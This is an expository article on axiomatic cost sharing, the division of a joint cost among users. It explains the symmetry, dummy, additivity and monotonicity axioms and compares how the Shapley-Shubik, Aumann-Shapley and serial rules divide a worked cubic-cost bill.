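# Cost-sharing axioms: why no single allocation rule has every desirable property

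## What is a cost-sharing problem, and what are the axioms?

Cost sharing is the division of a joint cost among the users who incurred it. Towns that draw on one reservoir have to do this, as do departments that share a computer network, and there is usually more than one sensible method. Economists mostly approach the problem by writing down axioms, which are properties that a good division ought to have, and then working out which formulas have them. Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, traces the approach to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work in cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of what groups can achieve together and how they might divide the proceeds.

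Suppose that two users share a production facility, where producing $t$ units in total costs $t^3$. The first user wants 2 units and the second wants 1, so the bill is $3^3 = 27$. How much should each pay? Charging by the unit gives 18 and 9, but both users can object that their units would cost less if produced alone: 8 for the first user and 1 for the second. These stand-alone costs add up to 9. The remaining 18 arises only because both users share the facility, so it can't be traced to either one.

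### The model

Moulin and Vohra (2003), in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, set out the standard model in a few lines. There is a fixed set $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ of agents, the users. Agent $i$ demands a quantity $x_i \ge 0$ of good $i$, and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is the list of demands. (Moulin and Vohra work with whole units; much of the literature allows any non-negative quantity.) The cost function $C$ assigns a total cost to every possible list of demands. It is zero when nobody demands anything and never falls when a demand rises. A cost-sharing rule is a formula $\varphi$ that turns $x$ and $C$ into cost shares $\varphi_1(x,C), \dots, \varphi_n(x,C)$, none of them negative, such that

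$$\sum_{i \in N} \varphi_i(x,C) = C(x).$$

This last condition is budget balance. The shares cover the bill exactly, with no deficit and nothing left over.

In general, each agent has their own good, and these goods may be different. The goods are homogeneous if the cost depends only on the total quantity, that is, if $C(x) = c(x_1 + \dots + x_n)$ for some function $c$ of one variable. The goods in the example are homogeneous, with $c(t) = t^3$.

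A rule takes the whole cost function as its input, not just the bill. In the example, a rule may use the fact that 2 units would have cost 8, even though the agents ordered 3 in total.

The model takes the agents' demands as given. It doesn't include how much the agents value the goods, so it can't be used to judge whether the first agent should have ordered a second unit. But an agent who knows the rule may consider its share of the cost when choosing how much to demand, and the axiom of demand monotonicity is partly a response to that.

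Surplus sharing is formally the same problem. The agents contribute inputs instead of demanding goods, $C(x)$ is the output they produce together, and $\varphi_i$ is what agent $i$ receives. For example, if two partners work 2 hours and 1 hour, and output is the cube of total hours, they have 27 to divide. Every formula still applies, but the intuitions apply less well, because a cap that seems to protect a small user when it limits what they pay seems to penalize a small contributor when it limits what they receive.

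### The axioms

Moulin sorts cost-sharing axioms into three kinds, which concern equity, incentives and structural invariance. Structural invariance means that describing or organising the same problem differently should not change the shares.

Symmetry is the plainest of the equity axioms. If $x_i = x_j$, and swapping the $i$-th and $j$-th demands never changes the value of $C$, then

$$\varphi_i(x,C) = \varphi_j(x,C).$$

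Symmetry requires a rule to charge two agents the same amount if they differ only in name. It does not apply in the example, because the agents demand different amounts.

The dummy axiom concerns an agent whose demand never affects the cost. If $C(z)$ does not vary with $z_i$, whatever the other demands are, then

$$\varphi_i(x,C) = 0.$$

The dummy axiom is motivated by the idea that nobody should pay for costs they are not responsible for. If the cost in the example were $x_1^3$, serving the second agent would be free and the total bill would be 8. A rule that always charged in proportion to demands would bill the second agent $8/3$ for a unit that cost nothing, so the dummy axiom excludes it. Moulin and Vohra prove that, for rules that satisfy additivity (defined below), the dummy axiom is equivalent to a condition that seems weaker, namely that if all agents but one are dummies, the remaining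 agent pays the whole bill.

Moulin and Vohra call dummy the central equity postulate of Shapley's theory, but it is a substantive position that one can reject. The rival principle is that agents with equal demands should pay the same, even if the cost function treats their demands differently. Post offices charge the same for rural and urban letters although rural delivery costs more, but they charge extra for international mail. No rule can always follow both principles. If the cost is $x_1^3$ and two agents each demand 1, the dummy axiom requires shares of 1 and 0 because only the first agent's demand affects the cost, while the rival principle requires one half each. Sprumont and Moulin (2005), in *Fair Allocation of Production Externalities*, base a separate theory on each principle, and call the two theories full responsibility and partial responsibility. Symmetry and dummy belong to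 full responsibility.

Two further equity axioms apply only to homogeneous goods. The average-cost property requires shares in proportion to demands:

$$\varphi_i(x,C) = \frac{x_i}{x_1 + \dots + x_n}\, c(x_1 + \dots + x_n).$$

The rationale is that identical units should have the same price. In the example, the price is 9 a unit, and the shares are 18 and 9. The axiom applies only to homogeneous goods, so it does not conflict with the dummy axiom the way proportional charging for all goods does.

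The upper bound limits what an agent pays to the cost of everyone demanding what that agent demands:

$$\varphi_i(x,C) \le c(n x_i).$$

This protects an agent with a modest demand from the cost of other people's large ones. If both agents in the example wanted 1 unit, the bill would be $2^3 = 8$, so the second agent should pay no more than 8. The first agent's cap is $4^3 = 64$, which has no effect because it exceeds the entire bill. The second agent's average-cost share is 9, which is above the cap of 8, so no rule can satisfy both axioms. This conflict depends on steeply rising costs. If each further unit costs no more than the last, the proportional share never exceeds the cap.

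Demand monotonicity is the incentive axiom. If agent $i$ raises a demand from $x_i$ to $x_i'$ while the other demands stay put, then

$$\varphi_i(x',C) \ge \varphi_i(x,C),$$

where $x'$ is the new list of demands. Without it an agent could sometimes cut his own bill by ordering units he did not want and throwing them away. The condition restricts only the share of the agent whose demand changes; the others may end up paying more or less than before. One could also defend it as a matter of fairness, and Sprumont and Moulin describe the monotonicity and invariance properties in this field as reflecting both normative and strategic concerns. The boundaries between Moulin's three kinds are not sharp.

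That leaves the two axioms of structural invariance. Additivity requires that if the cost is the sum of two cost functions, each share is the sum of the shares under each:

$$\varphi_i(x, C_1 + C_2) = \varphi_i(x, C_1) + \varphi_i(x, C_2).$$

*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011), which uses the cost-sharing model to divide a change in a function among its variables, defends additivity on procedural grounds. If a process splits into independent parts whose costs add up, dividing the cost of each part separately gives the same answer as dividing the total. For example, if a facility's costs consist of electricity and wages, each participant owes the same amount whether the facility divides the two bills separately or together, so nobody gains from arguing about how to lay out the accounts. Additivity is more a convenience than a principle of justice,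 but Moulin and Vohra describe it as the key to most of the axiomatic results in the field.

The example shows how much work the axiom can do. Expanding the cube gives

$$(x_1 + x_2)^3 = x_1^3 + 3x_1^2x_2 + 3x_1x_2^2 + x_2^3,$$

and at demands of 2 and 1 the four terms are 8, 12, 6 and 1. Each term is a legitimate cost function, so an additive rule has to divide them like four separate bills. The second agent is a dummy in the first term, and under the dummy axiom the first agent pays all 8 of it. In the same way the second agent pays the 1. Every rule that satisfies both axioms therefore charges the first agent at least 8 and the second at least 1, and the whole dispute is over the 18 in the two mixed terms.

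Scale invariance requires that changing the unit in which a good is measured should change no share. For any positive numbers $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$,

$$\varphi(x,C) = \varphi(\lambda x, C^{\lambda}),$$

where $\lambda x = (\lambda_1x_1, \dots, \lambda_nx_n)$ and $C^{\lambda}(z) = C(z_1/\lambda_1, \dots, z_n/\lambda_n)$ is the same cost written in the new units. Koster (1998), in *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing*, gives the obvious illustration: if a good goes by weight, it should make no difference whether one writes the amounts in kilos or in tons. Suppose that the first agent's good in the example comes in half-units. The demand becomes 4, the cost function becomes $(x_1/2 + x_2)^3$, the bill is still 27, and the shares must be what they were. In the new units the cost no longer depends on the plain sum of the demands, so the average-cost property does not apply to the rewritten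 problem directly. A scale-invariant rule with that property must nevertheless go on charging 18 and 9.

The axiom is most attractive when the goods are different in kind. A litre of water and a minute of computing time have no common measure of size, so a rule whose shares depended on comparing their sizes would depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

*Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1995 working paper, published in a journal in 1999) keeps additivity and dummy fixed and studies combinations of scale invariance, demand monotonicity, the average-cost property and the upper bound. Only some of these combinations are possible. In one setting, however, a single rule can be derived without those four axioms.

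### When each demand is 0 or 1

Suppose that each agent either takes a service or does without it, so that every demand is 0 or 1. The cost function then reduces to a list of costs $c(S)$, one for each group $S$ of agents who might take the service. This is the setting of Shapley's theorem of 1953: exactly one rule satisfies budget balance, additivity, dummy and symmetry. When all $n$ agents take the service, it charges agent $i$

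$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[c(S) - c(S \setminus \{i\})\bigr],$$

where the sum runs over all groups that contain $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of agents in $S$. The bracket is the cost that $i$ adds on joining the rest of the group. The fraction in front of it is the proportion of the $n!$ possible orders of arrival in which $i$ comes immediately after those other agents. So the share is the average, over all orders in which the agents might arrive, of what $i$ adds to the cost.

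Shapley's list had three axioms instead of the four above. The first, efficiency, as Sobolev states it in *Shapley value*, applies to any group $T$ such that agents outside $T$ never change the value of a group they join. It requires the shares of the members of $T$ to add up to the value of $T$. If $T$ is everybody, this is budget balance. If $T$ is everybody except one dummy, the others' shares already add up to the whole amount, so the dummy's share is zero.

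For two agents the proof of uniqueness takes a few lines. Write $a$ and $b$ for the costs of serving each agent alone and $d$ for the cost of serving both. One can build this cost function out of three pieces: a cost of $a$ that arises whenever agent 1 takes the service, a cost of $b$ that arises whenever agent 2 does, and an amount $d - a - b$ that arises only when both do. By dummy and budget balance, agent 1 pays all of the first piece and agent 2 all of the second. The agents are interchangeable in the third, so by symmetry they split it equally. Additivity then puts the pieces together:

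$$\varphi_1 = a + \frac{d-a-b}{2}, \qquad \varphi_2 = b + \frac{d-a-b}{2}.$$

If serving both agents together costs less than serving them separately, $d - a - b$ is negative, so it cannot be a cost. Moving that term to the other side of the equation before applying additivity gives the same answer. With more agents, there is one such piece for every group. Agents outside the group are dummies in that piece and those inside it are interchangeable, so the axioms again determine every agent's share.

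In the example, suppose the first agent takes 2 units or nothing, and the second takes 1 unit or nothing. Then $a = 8$, $b = 1$ and $d = 27$. The remaining $27 - 8 - 1 = 18$ arises only when both agents are present and is split equally, so the shares are $8 + 9 = 17$ and $1 + 9 = 10$. The averaging formula gives the same result. The first agent adds 8 if he arrives first and $27 - 1 = 26$ if he arrives second, which average to 17. The second agent adds 1 if he arrives first and $27 - 8 = 19$ if he arrives second, which average to 10.

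### When demands can take many values

This argument assumes that the first agent's two units come as one package. If the facility can deliver them separately, it can give the first agent one unit, serve the second agent, and then give the first agent the other unit. This makes three orders of service possible. In each order, the three units add 1, then 7, then 19 to the cost. Charging each increment to the agent who receives the unit gives the following cost shares.

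| Order of service, unit by unit | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 8 | 19 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 20 | 7 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 26 | 1 |

The middle row has no counterpart when the demands are packages. Budget balance, additivity and dummy permit any weighted average of the three rows, and symmetry does not single one out. Averaging the first and last rows gives 17 and 10 again, while averaging all three gives 18 and 9. Both methods treat the agents alike, and both extend to every list of whole-number demands without breaking any of Shapley's axioms.

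The proof of uniqueness breaks down for a cost of 1 that arises only when the first agent has received both units and the second agent has received one. Neither agent is a dummy, and they aren't interchangeable, because the first needs two units to trigger the cost and the second needs one. So neither the dummy axiom nor the symmetry axiom applies to this piece of the cost function, whereas in the 0-or-1 setting one of them applied to every piece. Averaging over the two orders that serve each agent's whole demand at once charges the first agent one half of the cost, while averaging over all three orders of individual units charges him two thirds.

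The number of possible orders grows quickly with the size of the demands. Two agents who want 10 units each can receive them in 184,756 orders, only two of which meet one agent's whole demand before starting on the other's. If quantities can be any non-negative numbers, there are infinitely many ways to raise the demands from zero to their final levels. The Shapley-Shubik, Aumann-Shapley and serial rules all satisfy the four axioms that sufficed in the 0-or-1 setting, but each divides the bill of 27 differently.

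## How do the three main rules divide the same bill?

In the running example, additivity and the dummy axiom leave only 18 of the 27 in dispute. The Shapley-Shubik rule divides the 18 into 9 and 9, the Aumann-Shapley rule into 10 and 8, and the serial rule into 15 and 3. All three are path rules, which raise the demands from zero and charge each increase in cost to the agent whose demand is rising, but each rule raises the demands along a different path.

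### The Shapley-Shubik rule

The second half of the name belongs to the economist Martin Shubik, who wrote about joint costs and internal pricing in a 1962 article that later work such as *On Demand Responsiveness in Additive Cost Sharing* cites. The rule treats each agent's whole demand as one package, which the facility either delivers or doesn't. Write $x_S$ for the list in which the agents in group $S$ have their full demands and everyone else has zero. Setting $c(S) = C(x_S)$ turns any cost-sharing problem into one where each demand is 0 or 1, and Shapley's formula then gives the shares. For two agents,

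$$\varphi_1(x,C) = \tfrac12\, C(x_1, 0) + \tfrac12\,\bigl[C(x_1,x_2) - C(0,x_2)\bigr],$$

and likewise for the second agent. In the example the shares are again 17 and 10, as they were when each agent took everything or nothing.

This rule bases fairness on a lottery over who comes first. When each further unit costs more than the last, everyone would like to come first and nobody has a better claim to do so, so each agent pays the average of what they would pay across all possible orderings. The second agent may find the result odd, because he pays 10 for his unit while the first agent pays 8.50 for each of hers. The reply is that either agent could have saved the whole 18 by staying away, so they are equally responsible for it, regardless of how much each ordered.

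The rule uses very little of the cost function. With two agents it needs three numbers, here 8, 1 and 27, and the cost of producing one unit for each agent does not affect the shares. With 20 agents, the exact formula needs a cost for each of 1,048,575 groups.

### The Aumann-Shapley rule

In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a theory of games in which there are infinitely many players and no single player matters. To apply it to costs, one treats every tiny portion of every demand as a separate player and lets the portions arrive in random order. By the time half of all the portions have arrived, they will almost certainly include about half of each agent's demand, and the same holds for any other fraction. So nearly every random order raises the demands along the straight line from zero to $x$, and the Aumann-Shapley rule charges each agent the marginal cost of their good along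 that line:

$$\varphi_i(x,C) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i}(t x_1, \dots, t x_n)\, dt.$$

The integral is good $i$'s price per unit, equal to its average marginal cost as production grows from zero to its final scale. In the example, the marginal cost of either good is $3(z_1+z_2)^2$. At the point $(2t, t)$ this equals $27t^2$, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 9. The first agent therefore pays 18 for two units and the second pays 9 for one.

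These are the average-cost shares, and the rule produces them whenever the goods are homogeneous. The rule is appealing because it extends the idea of a single price per unit to goods that are not interchangeable, whose quantities cannot be meaningfully added. *An Axiomatic Approach to the Allocation of a Fixed Cost Through Prices* (Mirman, Samet and Tauman, 1983) gives an example. A firm has two technologies. The first costs 3 for each unit of good 1 and 2 for each unit of good 2. The second costs 1 for each unit of either good, plus a fixed cost of 9. To make six units of each good, the firm uses the second technology and spends 21. But as production grows from zero in equal quantities, the first technology is cheaper for the first three units of each good, and the second is cheaper after that. The price of good 1 is therefore the average of 3 and 1, which is 2, and the price of good 2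 is the average of 2 and 1, which is 1.50.

Selling six units of each good at these prices brings in exactly 21. If the firm charged only the marginal cost of the technology it uses, it would collect 12 and fail to recover the fixed cost of 9. Under the Aumann-Shapley prices, good 1 contributes 6 of that 9 and good 2 contributes 3. This two-to-one split matches the savings from switching technology, which are 2 on each further unit of good 1 and 1 on each further unit of good 2.

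Telephone charges were an early application. Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, recounts that Louis Billera and colleagues used the theory in 1978 to set billing rates that divide the cost of a telephone service among its users. A justification in purely economic terms followed in 1982. Billera and Heath (1982), in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, showed that exactly one procedure for setting per-unit costs has four desirable properties, and Mirman and Tauman gave an axiomatisation of the same prices in the same year. In the version that Mirman and colleagues set out a year later there are five axioms. Budget balance, additivity and scale invariance are three of them, restated for prices. The other two are new here:

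- Positivity. If one cost function rises at least as fast as another at every step up to the quantities produced, no good has a lower price under the first.
- Consistency. Goods that play the same role in the cost function have the same price, and it is the price that a single combined good would have.

The consistency axiom links the pricing of several goods to the pricing of one. If a red car costs as much to make as a blue car, total cost depends only on the number of cars, so the axiom requires both colours to sell at the price of "a car". With only one good, budget balance sets that price equal to average cost, which is 9 a unit in the example.

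For cost functions with continuous derivatives and no fixed cost, the Aumann-Shapley prices are the only ones that satisfy all five axioms. In Haimanko's proof, which covers a different class of functions, additivity and positivity make the price of a good a weighted average of its marginal cost at points between zero and the final demands. The remaining axioms spread the weight evenly along the straight line from zero to those demands, with none elsewhere.

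The dummy axiom isn't on the list because it follows from the others, as Haimanko shows in a few lines. Suppose that the cost does not depend on good $j$, and replace good $j$ with equal quantities of two goods. A unit of the first counts as a third of a unit of good $j$, and a unit of the second counts as two thirds. By scale invariance and consistency, the second must have twice the price of the first. But neither affects the cost, so they play the same role and must have equal prices. Both prices must therefore be zero, and so must the price of good $j$.

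The proof that these prices are unique doesn't carry over to every cost function, partly because some cost functions have kinks. For example, if a channel has to carry the larger of two flows, its cost might be $\max(x_1, x_2)$. When both flows are equal, the straight line runs exactly along the points where the marginal costs are undefined. Haimanko handles such kinks by averaging over random directions, and proves that the resulting prices are again the only ones that satisfy the five axioms, both for piecewise linear costs and for convex costs whose marginal costs never fall as the scale of production rises.

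Fixed costs are harder to divide because they bring consistency and additivity into conflict. If the cost is $x_1 + x_2 + K$, where $K$ is due even if nobody orders anything, and each agent demands 1, consistency requires equal prices. But one can also split the cost into $x_1$ and $(x_2 + K)$ and price each part separately, and additivity then requires the second agent to pay all of $K$. Mirman and colleagues keep consistency, since nothing distinguishes the two goods, and weaken additivity so that it no longer determines how the fixed cost is divided between the parts. The goods then share the fixed cost in proportion to their Aumann-Shapley prices for the variable cost.

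These prices appeal to regulators largely for practical reasons. Mirman and colleagues recommend them for regulated monopolies and public agencies because they can be calculated from the cost structure and the quantities produced, without estimating how customers would respond to a price change. They also report that these prices always clear the market at some list of quantities. Neither point helps much in deciding whether a customer with a small order should pay the same price per unit as one whose large order made production expensive.

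### The serial rule for a single good

That question is the starting point of the serial rule, which Scott Shenker introduced in 1990 for agents who all want the same good. In their joint article, Moulin and Shenker (1992), in *Serial Cost Sharing*, number the agents from the smallest demand to the largest, so that $x_1 \le x_2 \le \dots \le x_n$. (In the running example this reverses the numbering.) The smallest user pays an equal share of what it would cost if everybody wanted as little as he does:

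$$\varphi_1 = \frac{c(n x_1)}{n}.$$

The next agent pays that amount too. In addition, everyone but the first agent shares equally in the cost of raising all their demands from $x_1$ to $x_2$:

$$\varphi_2 = \varphi_1 + \frac{c\bigl(x_1 + (n-1)x_2\bigr) - c(n x_1)}{n-1}.$$

The process goes on in this way, with one agent dropping out at each stage. Writing $s_k = x_1 + \dots + x_{k-1} + (n-k+1)x_k$ for the total quantity at stage $k$, and $s_0 = 0$, one has

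$$\varphi_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{c(s_k) - c(s_{k-1})}{n-k+1}.$$

In the running example, the first stage gives each agent one unit. Two units cost $2^3 = 8$, so each pays 4. The agent who wanted only one unit then drops out. The other agent's second unit raises the cost from 8 to 27, and she pays the full increase of 19, for a total of 23.

The stages are clearer with a third user. Suppose the demands are 1, 2 and 3, with the same cubic cost, so the bill is $6^3 = 216$. If each user took one unit, the cost would be 27, or 9 each. Raising the two larger demands to 2 brings the total to 5 units and the cost to 125, so those two users each owe another 49. The last unit adds 91, which the largest user pays alone. The shares are 9, 58 and 149, compared with 36, 72 and 108 if everyone paid the average cost per unit.

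Téjédo and Truchon (2001) explain in *Serial Cost Sharing in Multidimensional Contexts* that two axioms are enough to derive the serial rule. Agents with equal demands pay equal shares, and an agent's share does not depend on the size of any demand larger than his own, a property called independence of larger demands. If every demand is cut to the smallest one, $x_1$, the smallest user's share doesn't change, and since all $n$ demands are now equal, he pays $c(nx_1)/n$. If the other demands are then restored, but only up to the second-smallest, the second agent's share is the same as at the original demands. The first agent's share is already known, and the remaining agents, including the second, now have equal demands and split the rest equally. Repeating this step determines every share without using additivity.

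Incentives provide another argument for the serial rule. Moulin and Shenker consider agents who choose their own demands, with rising marginal cost and the usual convex preferences. Under the serial rule, if the agents keep ruling out demands that can't be in their interest, only one outcome remains. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing their demand alone. It is also stable against groups, since no group gains by changing its demands together. No other smooth cost-sharing rule guarantees a single Nash equilibrium for every combination of such preferences.

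### Average cost or serial shares?

For one good, the choice is largely about who bears the extra cost that large users cause. Suppose that the first agent in the running example wants 9 units instead of 2. Total demand is 10 and the bill jumps from 27 to 1,000. Under average-cost pricing the second agent, who still wants one unit, sees his share go from 9 to 100. Under the serial rule he goes on paying 4, and the other agent bears the entire increase. (The Shapley-Shubik rule would charge him 136.)

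The protection can work against the smaller user when marginal cost falls. Suppose one unit costs 10, two cost 16 and three cost 18. If both agents want one unit, each pays 8 under either rule. If the first agent then orders a second unit, average-cost pricing lowers the charge for both agents from 8 to 6 per unit. Under the serial rule, the first agent pays 10 for two units and the second still pays 8 for one. The second agent's share doesn't depend on the larger demand, so he gains nothing from the economies of scale the extra unit brings.

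Even with rising costs, the larger user has grounds to complain. In the original example, the second agent adds 19 to the bill by arriving after her, but pays 4. She could also have a friend order one of her two units. Three agents would then order one unit each and pay 9 each, so her two units would cost 18 instead of 23. Average-cost pricing prevents this, because splitting an order does not change the price of a unit.

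The rules divide the bill differently because they take different information into account. *Solutions for Cost Sharing Problems* (1998) points out that average-cost pricing uses only the total cost and the demands, whatever the shape of the cost function, while serial sharing also uses the cost at several intermediate quantities. In *Average Cost Pricing Versus Serial Cost-Sharing*, Moulin and Shenker (1994) express the contrast in axioms. They assume additivity for both rules and ask which other axioms each one requires.

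For average-cost pricing, one answer is monotonicity in the cost function: if production becomes more expensive at some quantities and cheaper at none, nobody should pay less. To see how much this requires, compare the cubic cost with a second cost function that charges a flat 9 a unit for the first three units and agrees with the cubic from there on. The second is never cheaper, so no agent may pay less under it. But both functions give a bill of 27 for three units, so no agent can pay more under it either, and the shares must be the same. At a flat 9 a unit the obvious shares are 18 and 9, and the axiom carries them over to the cubic. The serial rule violates it, because the larger user pays 18 under the flat price and 23 under the cubic, which is cheaper at every quantity below three. (Their second characterisation of average-cost pricing replaces monotonicity with a version of consistency.)

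The serial rule rests instead on an axiom called free lunch, which says that agent $i$ pays nothing if it would cost nothing to give every agent as much as agent $i$ demands. This is the special case of the upper bound where the bound is zero. For example, suppose a facility can produce two units for free but needs a new machine to produce more. If two agents demand 2 units and 1 unit, the agent who wants one unit should not have to pay for the machine. Téjédo and Truchon list two further conditions in the theorem. Fair ranking requires that an agent with a larger demand never pays less than one with a smaller demand, and separability requires that shares be proportional to demands when every unit costs the same.

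In the running example, these conditions determine the shares. The cubic cost consists of 8 for the first two units and 19 for going beyond two. Under free lunch the second agent pays none of the 19, and under fair ranking he pays at most half of the 8, so he pays at most 4.

To show that the second agent pays at least 4, we can write a flat price of 27 a unit as the cubic cost plus a remainder, $27t - t^3$. The remainder rises up to three units, and costs beyond that quantity can't affect the bill. It is 46 at two units and 54 at three, so by the same reasoning as before, the second agent pays at most 23 of it. He owes 27 for his unit at the flat price, so by additivity he pays at least 4 of the cubic cost. Together with the earlier upper bound, this makes his share exactly 4 and the other agent's 23.

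So additivity is compatible with both average-cost pricing and free lunch. Someone who thinks a user's bill should depend only on the actual total cost, and not on what the cost would have been at other quantities, ends up with average-cost pricing. Free lunch appeals to someone who thinks a user who demands little has a right to the cheap units.

### Extending the serial rule to different goods

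The 1992 formula adds up demands, which makes sense only for a single good. Friedman and Moulin extend it to different goods by letting all demands rise from zero at the same speed and stopping each one when it reaches its final level. At time $t$ the demand for good $j$ is $\min(t, x_j)$, and each agent pays the marginal cost of their own good along the way:

$$\varphi_i(x,C) = \int_0^{x_i} \frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i}\bigl(\min(t,x_1), \dots, \min(t,x_n)\bigr)\, dt.$$

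In the example, both demands rise together to $(1,1)$. Over that stretch, each agent's marginal cost is $3(2t)^2 = 12t^2$, which integrates to a charge of 4 each. The first agent's demand then rises alone from 1 to 2, and that agent pays the remaining 19. For homogeneous goods, this method always gives the same result as the 1992 formula.

"The same speed" makes sense only if units of different goods are comparable, which is doubtful when the goods differ in kind. Téjédo and Truchon describe a different extension, due to Yves Sprumont, that avoids this problem by comparing demands by what each would cost to produce alone. This extension is not additive, and Van Kolpin had shown in 1996 that no scale-invariant extension of the serial rule can be. Sprumont later returned to the additive version in *An Axiomatization of the Serial Cost-Sharing Method* (2010), which bases it on a stronger variant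 of demand monotonicity requiring that when several agents raise their demands together, they do not all end up paying less.

All three rules are now defined for goods of any kind, so we can apply each to the four terms of the expanded cube. Each cell gives the first agent's share, then the second's.

| Part of the cost | Amount | Shapley-Shubik | Aumann-Shapley | Serial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^3$ | 8 | 8, 0 | 8, 0 | 8, 0 |
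| $3x_1^2x_2$ | 12 | 6, 6 | 8, 4 | 11, 1 |
| $3x_1x_2^2$ | 6 | 3, 3 | 2, 4 | 4, 2 |
| $x_2^3$ | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Total | 27 | 17, 10 | 18, 9 | 23, 4 |

The Shapley-Shubik rule splits both mixed terms equally, because each is zero if either agent demands nothing. The Aumann-Shapley rule splits them in proportion to the exponents, so the agent whose demand is squared pays two thirds of the term, whatever the demands. Under the serial rule, the split depends on the sizes of the demands. When both agents have one unit, the term $3x_1x_2^2$ costs 3, of which the second agent has paid 2 and the first 1. The first agent's extra unit doubles the term to 6, and she pays the additional 3 alone because only she is still ordering.

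## Why do additivity and the dummy axiom leave only path rules?

The Shapley-Shubik, Aumann-Shapley and serial rules are all path rules because they all satisfy additivity and the dummy axiom. When demands are whole numbers and cost shares are never negative, a rule satisfies both axioms if and only if it is a weighted average of rules that each deliver the units in a fixed order and charge the cost of each unit to the agent who receives it. Wang proved this equivalence in *The additivity and dummy axioms in the discrete cost sharing model* (1999), and Moulin and Vohra later derived it from a more general theorem.

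In symbols, let $p$ stand for an order of delivery and $\varphi^p$ for the rule that follows it. Then

$$\varphi_i(x,C) = \sum_p w_p(x)\,\varphi_i^p(x,C),$$

where the weights $w_p(x)$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The weights may change with the demands, but they can't change with the cost function, and this is a real restriction. One might like to use the serial weights when further units cost more and more, to protect small users, and the Aumann-Shapley weights when further units get cheaper, so that small users share in the savings. No additive rule can do that.

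### Costs beyond the demands are irrelevant

The proof starts from the fact that the shares depend only on the costs of giving each agent at most what they demand. Moulin and Vohra call this independence of irrelevant costs and cite a 1995 article by Moulin for its proof.

Additivity, budget balance and non-negative shares are enough to show that if two cost functions $C$ and $C'$ agree at every list of quantities that gives no agent more than they demand, then each agent's share is the same under both. Let $G$ be a cost function that is zero at all those lists and increases beyond them, steeply enough that $H = G + C - C'$ never decreases. Then $H$ is also a cost function, and it is zero at the same lists. The total cost at the actual demands is therefore zero under both $G$ and $H$, and since no share is negative, every agent's share is zero under both. Because $C' + H = C + G$, additivity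 implies that the shares under $C'$ equal the shares under $C$.

In the running example, a fourth unit would add 37 to the cost. If it added 37,000 instead, because it required a new building, an additive rule would still have to divide the 27 in the same way. This may seem wrong if you think an agent should pay extra for bringing a facility close to its capacity, but it means nobody has to estimate the cost of quantities that nobody ordered. Because costs beyond three units don't affect the shares, this also fills a gap in the derivation of the serial shares, which treated $27t - t^3$ as a cost function although it falls once $t$ passes 3.

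### The proof for whole-number demands

With two agents, the possible stages of delivery form a grid. The point $(a,b)$ means agent 1 has received $a$ units and agent 2 has received $b$. Every delivery is a step to a neighbouring point. With demands of 2 and 1, the grid has six points and seven steps.

**Splitting the cost into jumps.** A jump function is a cost function that takes only the values 0 and 1 on the grid. It is 0 at the start and, once it has jumped to 1, stays there as quantities rise. Every cost function is a sum of multiples of jump functions, one for each level to which the cost can rise. The cubic cost, for example, is

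$$1 \times [\text{at least 1 unit}] + 7 \times [\text{at least 2 units}] + 19 \times [\text{at least 3 units}],$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Additivity means that an agent's share of the whole cost is the sum of its shares of these pieces. It also implies that multiplying a bill by seven multiplies every share by seven, and the same holds for fractions. This extends to all other positive multiples because shares can't be negative, so a larger multiple of the same bill never gives anyone a smaller share. With demands of 2 and 1 there are only eight jump functions, so the way a rule divides a bill of 1 in those eight cases determines how it divides every bill at those demands.

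In the step from $(a-1,b)$ to $(a,b)$, agent 1 receives her $a$-th unit while agent 2 has $b$. Let $T_{a,b}$ be the jump function that equals 1 if agent 2 has more than $b$ units, or if he has exactly $b$ and agent 1 has at least $a$. Giving agent 1 another unit raises this cost only at that step. We define the step's weight as agent 1's share of $T_{a,b}$.

Now take any jump function $J$. In some rows of the grid, meaning for some fixed quantities of agent 2, the cost jumps as agent 1 receives her units. For each such row $b$, let $a_b$ be the unit that triggers it. Then

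$$J + K = \sum_b T_{a_b,b} + L,$$

where $K$ and $L$ depend only on agent 2's quantity. ($K$ counts how many of these rows agent 2 has already passed, and $L$ is 1 in the rows where the cost arises even if agent 1 has nothing.) Agent 1 is a dummy in both $K$ and $L$, so she pays nothing towards either. By additivity, her share of $J$ is therefore the sum of the weights of the steps at which her own units trigger the cost.

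The same argument works for agent 2, with columns in place of rows. With more than two agents, a row fixes the quantities of everybody except the agent in question.

This settles the case that Shapley's proof could not handle, in which a cost of 1 arises only when agent 1 has two units and agent 2 has one. Agent 1's share must equal the weight of her step from $(1,1)$ to $(2,1)$, and agent 2's must equal the weight of his step from $(2,0)$ to $(2,1)$.

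The weights form a flow from the start of the grid to the end. To show this, take a point $z$ that is neither the start nor the end. Let $A$ be the jump function that equals 1 at $z$ and at every point above it, and let $B$ be the same function except that it is 0 at $z$. By budget balance, the shares add up to 1 under both functions. The same steps trigger the cost under both, except that steps into $z$ do so only under $A$ and steps out of $z$ only under $B$. So the steps into $z$ must have the same total weight as the steps out of it. Similar comparisons show that the steps leaving the start have a total weight of 1, as do the steps arriving at the final demands.

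The weights therefore behave like one litre of water running from the start of the grid to the end, splitting and merging on the way without leaking. Moulin and Vohra call this a unit flow. Writing $f_i(z)$ for the weight of the step that brings agent $i$ to $z$, and $z - e_i$ for the point one unit of good $i$ earlier, the shares are

$$\varphi_i(x,C) = \sum_{z} f_i(z)\,\bigl[C(z) - C(z - e_i)\bigr],$$

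where the sum runs over the points of the grid at which agent $i$ has at least one unit.

To turn the flow into orders of delivery, we follow steps with positive weight from the start to the end, then subtract the smallest weight on that path from every step on it. The path gives one order, and the amount subtracted is its weight. What remains is still a flow, with at least one fewer step in use, so we can repeat this until nothing is left.

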